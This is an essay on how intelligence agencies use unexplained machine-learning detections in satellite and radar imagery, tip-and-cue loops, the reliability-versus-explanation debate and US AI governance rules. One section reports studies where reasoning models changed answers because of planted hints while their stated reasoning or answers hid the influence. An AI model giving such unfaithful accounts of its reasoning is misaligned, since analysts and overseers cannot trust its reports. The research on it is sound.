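# Using machine detections that analysts cannot explain: from directing attention to finished intelligence assessments

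## From a machine detection to a finished assessment

Intelligence agencies use machine-learning models to search satellite images, radar scans, video and other data much faster than human analysts can. A detection is a model's output indicating that an object, person, event or pattern of interest may be present. Many detections are unexplained, meaning that they come without reasons. The analyst sees a box on an image, perhaps with a score, and has nothing to check in that particular case, however well the model has performed in the past. Agencies commonly apply a lead-only rule to unexplained detections, which lets a detection start an inquiry but doesn't let it justify by itself a judgment or a step that harms or restricts anyone.

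The growing volume of data creates pressure to use these outputs. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and map data, says the amount of such data could triple over five to ten years. The agency uses models to send tip-offs to "systems, collectors and analysts", so some tip-offs go to machines rather than to people who could ask for a reason. Its best-known programme is Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI into military work and which now supplies large volumes of detections to military users in several places. NGA reports having models that match or exceed people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but it gives no error rates with that claim.

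### One detection, five uses

Suppose a model scans radar images of farmland overnight and flags a possible missile launcher beside a road. The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from reflected radar pulses, so it works in the dark and through cloud. People find these pictures hard to read. *xView3-SAR* (2022), which presents a large collection of radar images for training ship detectors, describes vessels at medium resolution as a few bright pixels on a cluttered background. A launcher is smaller than most ships, and an analyst examining the flagged patch may see nothing decisive even in a sharper image.

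The agency could use this one detection in five ways:

1. **Re-task a satellite.** Software or a collection manager points an optical satellite at the roadside on its next pass. If the model was wrong, the agency has lost one picture of somewhere else.
2. **Put the scene in an analyst's queue.** A false alarm costs some minutes of attention, and whatever the analyst would have looked at instead.
3. **Send out a raw report.** Other agencies and military units receive the place, the time and the label "possible launcher" before anyone has worked out what it means.
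4. **Support a finished assessment.** An analyst uses the detection in a product that states a judgment to decision-makers, for instance that a government is moving missiles towards a border.
5. **Put the site, or a person there, on a target list.** An error here can kill someone.

A tier is a class of uses for which an agency requires the same level of understanding and checking, and a gate is the check that a detection must pass before it may enter a higher tier. The lead-only rule places re-tasking and queueing in a permissive tier, and assessments and targeting behind gates. The rule is much less clear about where the raw report belongs. A detection also need not pass through the five uses in order. NGA says that Maven's detections feed several other platforms. A unit that receives a detection on one of those platforms could nominate a target without a finished assessment.

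### Tipping and cueing

Practitioners call the re-tasking of sensors "tipping and cueing". A tip is a message that something may be worth looking at. A cue is the resulting instruction, which directs a sensor, a collector or an analyst to a particular place, person or time. The practice is easiest to see at sea because companies and fisheries authorities describe it openly.

Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Crews who want to fish illegally or hide a cargo can switch the transponder off, but radar still detects the ship. A radar detection with no matching broadcast is therefore suspicious, though it proves little, because weak signals, patchy satellite reception and interference also leave gaps in a ship's track (Geospatial World, *New Satellite Technology to Track Dark Ships*).

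The Marshall Islands tried the method in a fisheries campaign across more than two million square kilometres of water, which Vantor describes in *Marshall Islands' "Operation Nightwatch" strengthens maritime sovereignty*. Early each morning, the company's system ordered radar scans of wide areas. When a scan showed a presumed dark vessel, the system cued a high-resolution optical satellite to photograph the spot. A second company, Starboard Maritime Intelligence, combined the results with AIS and other tracking data to rank the vessels, and a patrol aircraft then flew out to look. The system detected 43 vessels in and around the zone, and the partners narrowed these to six high-priority targets. An average of four hours passed between first detection and a check from the air. These figures come from Vantor's account of its own product, and it does not report how many radar detections proved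 false. Still, by the time officers could act against a crew, people had a photograph and had seen the vessel from an aircraft, so they no longer had to rely on the radar model's detection.

Analysts use radar and optical sensors for different steps because the sensors have different strengths. The European Space Agency's guide *Ship detection* describes using synthetic aperture radar (SAR) to find vessels and optical data to validate their type. The optical step fails most often. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), a proposal for combining such evidence, notes that people can inspect optical images more easily, but that cloud, light, glint and the timing of satellite passes limit confirmation.

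Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025), in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*, set out what happens when software runs the whole loop. They demonstrated their design on ships off the US East Coast. A model predicts where a ship should be from its recent track, and the system raises a tip when the prediction error φ exceeds a threshold θ. Each tip then gets a priority score

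s = α(1 − θ/φ) + (1 − α) / (1 + log(1 + Δ)),

where Δ is the number of hours for which the forecast of the ship's position stays reliable, and α sets the balance between how odd the behaviour is and how urgent the look is. Take a ship 30 kilometres from its predicted position, a threshold of 10 kilometres, a forecast good for two hours and α = 0.5. The oddity term is 0.67, the urgency term is about 0.48, and the score comes to 0.57. The formula would give the same 0.57 to a smuggler and to a captain avoiding a storm.

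An analyst could at least plot that ship's track and see the deviation. Another of the system's triggers gives the analyst less to examine. A neural network compresses each new image of a place into a list of numbers, and the software raises a tip when that list is too far from the average of the lists for past images. The analyst can tell from the tip that the scene has changed, but not what changed.

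The system turns each tip into one or more cues. It can make a cue's value decay as s·e^(−λt), where s is the starting value and t is the hours since detection. At a decay rate λ of 0.3 per hour, a cue keeps 22% of its value after five hours; at 1.0 it keeps less than 1%. An optimiser picks the most valuable set of cues that the satellites can serve, models analyse the new pictures, and their reports can generate further tips. No step in the cycle requires a person. That is probably harmless when the targets are ships and the satellite time is spare, but because cues can lose value this quickly, anyone running such a loop has a reason to avoid pausing for human checks.

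Engineers are further shortening the process of detecting and identifying ships. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) reports tests aboard the satellite CogniSAT-6 of software that monitors changes in vessels. The radar company ICEYE advertises a tool that identifies ships directly from radar images, reducing the need for optical confirmation. If users skip that confirmation, they won't have an optical image that a person could check.

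### Raw reporting and finished assessment

Intelligence services both observe the world for decision-makers and interpret it for them. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes this in *AI and Expertise* as the delegation of senses and of "sense-making". Raw reporting is mostly observation. It passes on what one source or sensor produced, which in the running example might be coordinates, the time of the radar pass and the model's label. A finished assessment answers a question that someone in government needs answered. To write one, analysts form hypotheses, weigh competing interpretations, decide how confident they are and bring out dissent, according to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026).

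A detection helps with some parts of an assessment more than others. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, distinguishes puzzles, which new information can solve, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour. A detection can help establish whether a launcher stands beside the road, which is a puzzle, but even a perfect detector could not explain why a government sent it there, which is a mystery.

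McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the US rules for finished products to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress passed a law in 2004 that led to common standards for all the US intelligence agencies. The current text is *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Four of its requirements are hard to meet in the launcher case.

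Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, including possible deception by an adversary. A detector's error rates, measured on known cases under stated conditions, would partly meet this requirement. But they would not show whether a particular detected object is an inflatable decoy of a kind the testers never tried.

They must also express uncertainty and explain its causes. The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. A model's score of 0.9 justifies "very likely" only if somebody has established that about nine in ten flags with that score, in similar terrain, are correct. Even then, the analyst could give a number but could not explain why this case is more or less doubtful than average.

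The directive also requires a clear separation of underlying information from assumptions and judgments. McMahon, a serving US analyst who wrote the paper during a fellowship at Harvard, uses a surveillance report to show what this would require of a generative AI tool. The tool should report that the subject drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, because "drove evasively" is a characterisation that needs support. The label "launcher" is also a conclusion, and the observations that would support it (a length, a shape, tracks leading off the road) are missing.

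Finally, analysts must assess plausible alternatives. They can easily list a crane, a timber lorry and a decoy, but if they don't know the reasons for the detection, they will find it hard to argue that a crane is less likely than the object the machine reported.

These requirements do not ban analysts from using detections they cannot explain. ICD 203 also requires analysis to be timely and to draw on all available sources, and it warns analysts against avoiding difficult judgments for fear of error. An analyst who left the launcher out altogether might therefore also breach the directive. McMahon observes that ICD 203 does not explicitly address technology. The later US directive on AI, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, refers back to ICD 203 on analytic bias.

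### The compromise and its critics

The strongest case for the lead-only rule holds even if analysts do not trust the model. Agencies cannot look everywhere, and a detector with a decent record is a better guide to where to look next than habit or chance. Looking then produces new evidence. If the optical satellite photographs a launcher, the analyst's judgment rests on the photograph, which colleagues can examine and dispute, and no longer on the original detection. If the photograph shows a crane, the error has done very little harm. A finished assessment has no such correction built in, because its reader relies on the analyst to have weighed the evidence already. If an error leads to a strike or an arrest, it may be impossible to correct.

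The fullest published statement of this position is *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a British report from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's Joint Intelligence Organisation commissioned it. The report concludes that complex "black box" systems "may be valuable earlier in the intelligence pipeline", but that using them as the sole basis for a strategic decision would strain the principles of rigour, source validation and transparency. Participants in the research expected a system's output to inform a high-stakes decision only after it had been corroborated by reporting that a human can interpret. This condition does not require anyone to explain the model.

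Part of the evidence is an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to invented outputs from a plausible classification system, in a scenario about election security. All were uncomfortable with outputs that nobody could interpret. They trusted AI more to identify events than to determine causes, and considered it "useful for triggering investigation and determining the direction for further information gathering", but not enough on its own for high-stakes action. The exercise is good evidence of what senior British officials would accept in 2024, but it did not measure whether their caution led to better decisions, so it is weak evidence of what works. Hughes and colleagues did not study operational and tactical decisions, or the use of AI to justify investigations or warrants. They expect the demand for corroboration may soften as people grow used to AI.

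Some practitioners would find even this too lax. McMahon holds that analysts who use an AI tool "will need an ability to understand and explain how results were achieved". He is writing mainly about generative tools, but if his condition applied to the launcher, the analyst would have to be able to explain the detection as soon as the scene reached the queue. The early uses may also be less harmless than the compromise assumes. Hughes and colleagues themselves warn that an initial AI report of an imminent attack could influence decision-makers' sense of the threat even after human analysts had judged the risk lower, and that a biased model can steer collection towards data that confirm its bias. They offer these as illustrations, without measurements. If they are right, the detection can still affect the assessment after the photograph arrives.

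Pressure from the other side is stronger, although most of it concerns AI in general rather than the lead-only rule. "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said, as reported by DiMolfetta (2026) in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. The agency's deputy director had already disclosed in April 2026 that one of its projects had produced an intelligence product entirely by machine, according to UjasusiBlog's *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026). A machine-written text can still follow the lead-only rule, since it can cite sources that a reader can check. Balis and O’Neill write in *Trust in AI*, a paper on military command for the London defence institute RUSI, that the usual insistence on "meaningful human control" is no longer an adequate response because AI is spreading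 and improving so fast.

A proposal from inside the CIA may matter more than any of these statements. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), by a retired officer and two of the agency's strategists, calls for replacing the traditional cycle of collection, analysis and dissemination with a system in which the three run concurrently and adapt to one another in real time. The compromise needs a point at which a lead becomes a judgment and somebody can check it, and it is not obvious where that point would fall in such a system.

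Three questions remain. The first is where exactly the lines lie, since a raw report reaches people who can act on it and a watchlist entry may begin as a request for more information. The second is how much understanding to require given the stakes, since a false alarm and an ignored launcher can both kill. The third is whether the lines hold when time is short. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert review, finds that explanations may directly affect decisions where people have enough time to review and process them. Analysts may not have that time with a mobile launcher, which can drive away before the cloud clears.

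## What it means for a detection to be unexplained

An analyst using a model such as the launcher detector can have four things: reasons for a particular detection, knowledge of how the model works in general, a track record measured under stated conditions, and knowledge of the data, meaning both the pictures that engineers used to train the model and the image it has just processed. A detection is unexplained when the analyst lacks the reasons for it, whether or not the other three are available. The analyst can have any of the four without the others, and each lets the analyst do something different. People often call such a model a black box, but that term does not specify which of the four the analyst lacks.

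### Four kinds of understanding

A reason here means an observation about the particular case that bears on whether a launcher is there and that an analyst can confirm. Suppose the system reports an object 12 metres long, with a raised section at one end and wheel tracks leading off the road. The analyst can measure the object and look for the tracks, and may notice that the raised section is the roof of a shed. Reasons let someone catch an error in the case at hand without statistics. If a trainee in her first week offered the same three observations, a colleague could check them without knowing how often she is right. But the analyst can't tell from these observations how often objects of that description turn out to be cranes.

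Knowing how the model works in general helps people predict where it will fail, and doesn't require following the arithmetic through millions of parameters. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), a primer for analysts who combine many kinds of source, argues that they can judge a tool's outputs without being able to build or operate it, provided they understand the concepts behind it. For a radar model, it is very useful to know which part of the picture determines the label.

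In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. A modern network identified the vehicle correctly in 99.1% of test images. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and retrained the network. It still identified 73.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each type of vehicle evidently differs enough to reveal the type, in both the training and test images.

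A second experiment used a newer set of images covering 40 civilian vehicles. After training on two simple scenes, the network identified 96.8% of vehicles correctly in new pictures of those scenes, but only 22.8% in pictures of three new, cluttered scenes. When Shaya hid everything except the vehicle, accuracy in the cluttered scenes rose to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. An engineer who knew that the network relied on the background could have predicted more errors on unfamiliar farmland, but not whether any particular label was right.

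These networks received small pictures that already contained a vehicle, so Shaya tested only whether they could name it. Radar engineers call that stage classification and the earlier stage, finding a candidate in a large image, detection, which is a narrower sense of the word than the one used here (*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, 2025). The earlier stage may have a similar problem. *SED-FOD* (2026), a paper on adapting radar detectors to new sensors, notes that detectors trained under uniform imaging conditions often generalise poorly.

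A model's track record lets an analyst estimate the probability that a flag is right, even if nobody understands the model, but the analyst also needs to know how common launchers are. Suppose that in tests the model flagged 90% of launchers and one in every 1,000 patches of ground without a launcher. If one patch in 10,000 holds a launcher, a scan of a million patches covers 100 launchers. The model flags 90 of them and about 1,000 patches without one, so a flag is right about 8% of the time. If one patch in 500 held a launcher during a mobilisation, the same error rates would make a flag right about 64% of the time. Both percentages describe the flags as a group.

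Users who know what data a network was trained on can judge whether its past accuracy applies to a new image. For radar images, one relevant factor is the angle at which the radar looks down at the ground. With the amount of training data held fixed, Shaya found an average accuracy of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Accuracy was worse for vehicle types with no training pictures from the test angle when other types did have them. With a 45-degree gap, the network named 22.4% of pictures correctly when no vehicle type had training pictures from the test angle. When three-quarters of the types had such pictures, accuracy on the remaining quarter fell to 9.0%, and the network labeled 89.5% of their pictures as a type it had been trained on from that angle. A user would have seen good results for most vehicles and no "unknown" label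 to warn that the rest were unreliable. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of a new image, which is always known, with the nearest training angle for each candidate vehicle, and passing the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This check doesn't require understanding how the network works.

The analyst also needs to know about the data to judge whether a second source is independent. Suppose another company's model, with the same error rates as the first, flags the same roadside, and launchers again appear in one patch out of 10,000. The second flag raises the probability of a launcher from 8% to about 99% if the two models make their mistakes independently, but the probability stays at 8% if the second model repeats every mistake of the first.

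Models that share training data are likely to share weaknesses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, trained eight networks of varied design on the MSTAR pictures. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players, to work out how much the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground each contributed to a correct answer. The ground's share ranged from 27% to 50% across the networks. Shaya found that a network prepared on some 180,000 radar images relied on the same shortcut even more than the first, which had learned from ordinary photographs. It scored 79.2% with the vehicle removed. Neither study measured how often two models fail on the same picture, so the true figure for a second flag could lie anywhere between 8% and 99%. An analyst who knows that both companies trained on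 the same public images should assume a figure near the bottom of that range.

### Can a track record replace reasons?

The argument for relying on detections that analysts cannot explain draws heavily on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed a theory of how cancer recurs, which clinical trials later showed to be wrong. If careful testing is a better guide than a good explanation, some patients will die under a rule that favours explainable models over more accurate ones. The same reasoning applies in intelligence, where a simpler model may miss a launcher that a more accurate one would detect.

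Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. On their account, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's result if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. They adopt four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether a result is an artefact of the model, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert judgment.

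They also argue that transparency cannot do what its supporters want. To make an opaque model transparent, engineers typically write a second program that produces a heat map or a decision tree. The user then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque as the first. This objection is strong against explanations that the user has to take on trust, but much weaker against the 12-metre measurement, because the analyst can repeat that without relying on either program.

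Reliabilists also require more than a track record. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network from 2016 that sorted about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. To check for overfitting, its developers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%, as expected. Durán still denies that anyone is justified in believing a person to be a criminal because of their face. For him, reliability is a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, and is "not merely a matter of track record". Scientific practice and knowledge of the subject must also support the claim that a model is reliable. An agency that accepts a launcher detector because of one good test score therefore can't cite Durán in support.

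In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, takes the opposite side. She wants engineers to build models for such decisions that people can follow from the start, and she denies that this must reduce accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and interpreting the results exposed faults in the data and led to significant improvements. But many items in the grid data, such as the records of a cable or a manhole inspection, mean something to an engineer, whereas a radar pixel means very little by itself. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, although she thinks designers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. Her evidence against a trade-off between accuracy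 and interpretability is therefore weaker for the launcher than for a model that scores people on a few recorded facts.

Another of Rudin's arguments applies to intelligence work with little change, because analysts, like judges, have to combine a model's output with information from elsewhere. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its score ignores the seriousness of the current crime. A judge may not know this, and one who does must guess how far to adjust the score. Suppose an informant reports that launchers have been using this road. If the model already gives extra weight to objects near roads, the score reflects part of the informant's report, and an analyst who adds it again will be too confident. The analyst can't tell from the model's track record how much to add, unless the testers happened to measure cases with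 and without such a report.

The other main reply is that error rates may not carry over to new conditions, and the fall from 96.8% to 22.8% in Shaya's experiment shows how large the change can be. Medicine deals with this by testing drugs on patients similar to those who will take them and by monitoring the drugs' effects afterwards. The comparison with medicine is weakest where an adversary chooses the conditions. Unlike a disease, a missile brigade may be able to work out which terrain the tests left out and move there, and intelligence agencies seldom have enough confirmed cases to repeat the tests.

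On balance, the reliability side is right about large numbers of similar detections in stable conditions, where a good track record can justify a probability estimate that an explanation would not improve. But it has no method for catching an error in the particular detection an analyst is looking at. Durán and Jongsma also don't think that a justified belief settles what to do. In their example, an algorithm reliably warns of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once and others would wait for symptoms, and both groups would be putting safety first.

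### Explanations that do not match the model

Software can attach an explanation to the launcher detection within seconds, usually as a heat map or a paragraph of text. Either may look convincing but misrepresent what produced the label.

A saliency map is a heat map that colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to the model. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, notes that such maps are popular and that users find them intuitive. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple test of whether they depend on the model at all. The researchers replaced a trained image classifier's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back through the network until nothing it had learned was left. They redrew the maps as they went and measured how similar each one was to the original. A map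 that describes the model should change a great deal when the model no longer works.

Two of the methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps however much of the network the researchers destroyed, while plain gradient maps and GradCAM changed. In a second test, the team shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though the networks could only guess on new images. The Guided BackProp map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit. The maps that failed these tests closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. An analyst who saw a crisp outline around the launcher would naturally conclude that the model had based its label on the launcher, even though it might have based the label on the field.

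Later work disputes which methods fail. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on specially made images in which only one of several objects determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed. It does not dispute the rule that a map unaffected by the model is useless for explaining it. Agencies can apply that rule to models that locate objects by using the randomisation tests adapted in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives some support to Rudin's hopes about images. It presents a classifier designed to be interpretable, whose maps changed greatly when its weights were randomised.

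A map that passes the test may still explain little, however. Even a faithful map shows where the model's evidence lies but not how the model used it. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps for "launcher" and "crane" could be just as similar for the same image.

A language model that also accepts images can seem to solve this problem by explaining its detection in writing, for example by stating that it sees a long vehicle with a raised launch tube. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether language models disclose what influenced their answers. Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint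 was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If a model switched to the wrong answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

In 10,276 of the experiment's 41,832 runs, a hint supplied as text changed the answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for the claim about an earlier conversation. A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers, so someone who saw only the answers would not have learned of the hint.

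The exact rates are uncertain because Young used another language model as the judge, and a second method of classifying the same cases put the overall rate at 82.6%. The hints were also more explicit than those in earlier studies, which may have made them easier to acknowledge. Even at 82.6%, about one influenced answer in six came with reasoning that did not mention the hint. The problem may be worse with images. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models that accept images rarely mention subtle biases in the image, but mention explicit biases in the text more often.

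Some researchers think such tests are too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of themselves help others predict their behavior. About 7% of explanations from leading models in the 2026 study were so misleading that every model using them made the wrong prediction, compared with about 15% for small models. Explanations can evidently be informative on average and still leave out the one fact that matters. In the launcher case, that fact might be that the model's instructions included an earlier report that launchers were expected in the district. The model could repeat the report's conclusion but justify it by describing the object's shape, and the analyst would then count the report and the detection as two independent sources.

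A written explanation can still be useful if the analyst treats it as a list of claims about the world. If it mentions wheel tracks and the analyst confirms that they are there, they are a reason to suspect a launcher, whether or not the model used them. This evidence may be one-sided, because the explanation could omit features that suggest a crane. If the radar image shows only a few bright pixels, the analyst may have nothing to check the explanation against.

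### A scale of understanding

The following scale puts the four kinds of understanding in an order that makes different uses easier to compare.

| Level | What the analyst has | What it allows in the launcher case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Bare score | A label and a number | Sorting flags by score, with no idea how many are right |
| 1. Track record | Error rates from known cases under stated conditions | A probability for flags as a group, if tonight resembles the tests |
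| 2. Matched record | Level 1, plus enough knowledge of the training data and tonight's image to show that the record applies | A probability for flags in this terrain and at this angle, and a judgment on whether a second source is independent |
| 3. Tested workings | Level 2, plus tests of what the model relies on | Predicting failure in new terrain or against a new decoy |
| 4. Checkable reasons | Observations about this case that the analyst can confirm without trusting the model | Spotting an error in this detection |

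Detections at levels 0 to 3 are unexplained. The order of those levels is partly a convention. For example, an engineer may know a model's weaknesses before anyone has measured its error rates, but the detection stays at level 0 because nobody can yet attach a probability to it. A heat map or a written explanation does not raise a detection's level until somebody has tested the method or confirmed what the text describes.

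Level 4 does not depend on the levels below it. If an optical photograph shows a launch tube, the case moves directly from level 0 to level 4. But nobody has learned anything more about the radar model, so its next detection will also start at level 0.

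## How official rules draw the tiers

When governments regulate AI in intelligence work, they sort its uses by risk rather than on a scale of understanding like this one, and they attach duties to the riskier uses. The published rules draw the lines between uses in four ways.

The oldest way to set the tiers is by type of product. A finished assessment has to meet stricter requirements than a raw report, whether a person or a machine wrote it. This distinction is easy to apply because agencies already sort their products, but it gives little protection when somebody acts on a raw report. Officials also set tiers by how much a judgment relied on the machine, using phrases such as "sole means" and "principal basis". To apply these phrases, someone has to work out how large the machine's contribution was.

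If rules set tiers by how much a decision affects a person, they control a model that helps decide who may enter a country more tightly than one that counts lorries. Under a disclosure rule, the agency may use the output as long as it tells the reader that a machine produced it. This informs readers, but it also leaves them to judge how far to trust the output, which the analyst may not have been able to do.

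### The US framework of October 2024

All four lines appear in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), a companion to President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25. President Trump has rescinded it, but later rules still refer to it. The archived copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) separately lists prohibited uses and "high-impact" uses, which agencies could adopt only with safeguards.

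Analysis made entirely by machine was on both lists. Agencies could not issue "reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs" without warning the reader, and using AI as "a sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis" counted as high-impact. Read together, these entries let an agency publish an assessment based only on a model's output if it labelled the product and carried out the safeguards, so the framework was more permissive than the lead-only rule. The entries describe cases like the machine-written product that the CIA disclosed in April 2026.

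The high-impact entry covers only finished analysis, but the warning requirement covers "reports" as well as analysis, so it probably applied to a raw report of a possible launcher.

When a person's freedom was at stake, a smaller role for AI was enough to trigger the safeguards. The White House presumed a use to be high-impact if AI "controls or significantly influences" the classification of someone as a known or suspected terrorist, and the classification could affect matters such as their safety, liberty, job or ability to enter the country. AI could influence the final determination of a person's immigration status if the agency applied the safeguards, but it could not make that determination itself.

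The high-impact list was not exhaustive. Agencies had to review every existing and planned use, and to treat it as high-impact if the output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety, among other things. Applied to the five uses of the launcher detection, the framework gives these results:

| Use of the detection | Treatment under the 2024 framework |
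|---|---|
| Re-task a satellite | On neither list; safeguards encouraged but not required |
| Put the scene in an analyst's queue | The same |
| Send out a raw report | Warning needed if the report rests solely on AI; safeguards only if it is a principal basis for a risky decision |
| Support a finished assessment | Warning needed if the analysis rests solely on AI; safeguards if AI is the sole means of producing it, or a principal basis for a risky decision |
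| Put the site or a person on a target list | Safeguards if the detection is a principal basis for the action; separate conditions on estimating civilian casualties; a Pentagon directive covers autonomous weapons |

The first two rows contain the permissive tier of the lead-only rule, but only because the drafters left these uses off their lists. No provision in the framework explicitly allows a detection to start an inquiry. An agency could also have concluded that re-tasking was high-impact in some cases, such as when moving a satellite left a border unwatched during a crisis.

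### Safeguards and waivers

Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to begin applying the safeguards to high-impact uses. They had to write down what the AI was for, show that it suited the task better than the alternatives, and document how it might fail. They could not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. They had to test the AI in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. They also had to train operators, guard against over-reliance, make named people accountable and keep monitoring performance.

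These steps correspond fairly well to the lower levels of the scale of understanding. Realistic tests produce a track record, which is level 1. The framework also required agencies to assess, as far as practicable, whether a model's data covered the range of inputs it might meet, which is much of level 2. Documented failure modes and operators who know generally how the system works partly meet level 3. No safeguard required level 4, a reason that someone could check in the particular case, so an agency could have complied in full while giving its analyst only a box on a radar image and a score.

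There is a case for not requiring explanations, because one set of rules had to cover translation software, image detectors and language models, and what counts as an explanation differs for each. A general duty to explain might also have encouraged agencies to attach heat maps that look convincing but do not show how the model works. However, the framework required "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" without specifying what the overseer should be able to examine. For a launcher detection, the overseer might get a second sensor's picture or just a button marked "approve".

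An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the safeguards for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to consult officials such as those responsible for civil liberties, and determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety; create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations; or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. The head of the department and the president's national security adviser had to be told of each waiver within three days, while the public would get only an annual count of waivers. The waiver power did not extend to the prohibited list, so an agency could have waived the testing of a machine-written assessment but would still have had to include the warning on it.

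The White House gave federal employees more procedural protection than it gave suspects. Agencies had to tell an employee when AI had informed an adverse decision about their job, and offer human consideration of an appeal where practicable. People whom a model had helped to classify as suspected terrorists got neither, although agencies had to have a general procedure for complaints. Secrecy partly explains the difference, since a warning could help a real terrorist. But it also made it harder for people wrongly classified as suspects to correct the error than for employees, who had less to lose.

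### Accountability, notice and citation

Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the main AI directive for the US intelligence agencies, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. The directive, usually called ICD 505, makes staff "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, no matter how much the AI contributed. It also requires agencies to audit their models, record them in a central registry and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance.

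The directive's disclosure rule covers more than the framework's did. Agencies must tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when data were "produced or substantially influenced" by an agency's AI. The duty to tell the reader therefore remains even after an analyst edits a machine's output. But agencies may withhold the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods, and those reasons are common in intelligence work. The directive also mostly exempts unmodified AI tools that anyone can use for free on the same terms.

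Another provision requires that staff be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" a model's findings when appropriate. How much this helps depends on what they know. An analyst with an optical photograph can reject the launcher detection because the photograph shows a crane. An analyst who knows that the model does badly on cluttered farmland can doubt the detection but can't refute it. An analyst with only a score can disagree but has no grounds to, and would have to defend that disagreement if the launcher turned out to be real. ICD 505 also says that AI should, when relevant, be designed so that staff can follow the analytic standards in ICD 203. That could in effect require reasons for a finding, but it doesn't specify how much explanation is needed.

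ICS 206-01, a standard on citing sources that ODNI issued on 2 December 2024, sets more specific duties. It covers information that is public or for sale, including commercial satellite images, and replaced a 2017 version that did not mention AI. A former Army intelligence officer told Federal News Network that it applies to all-source analysis as well as open-source reporting.

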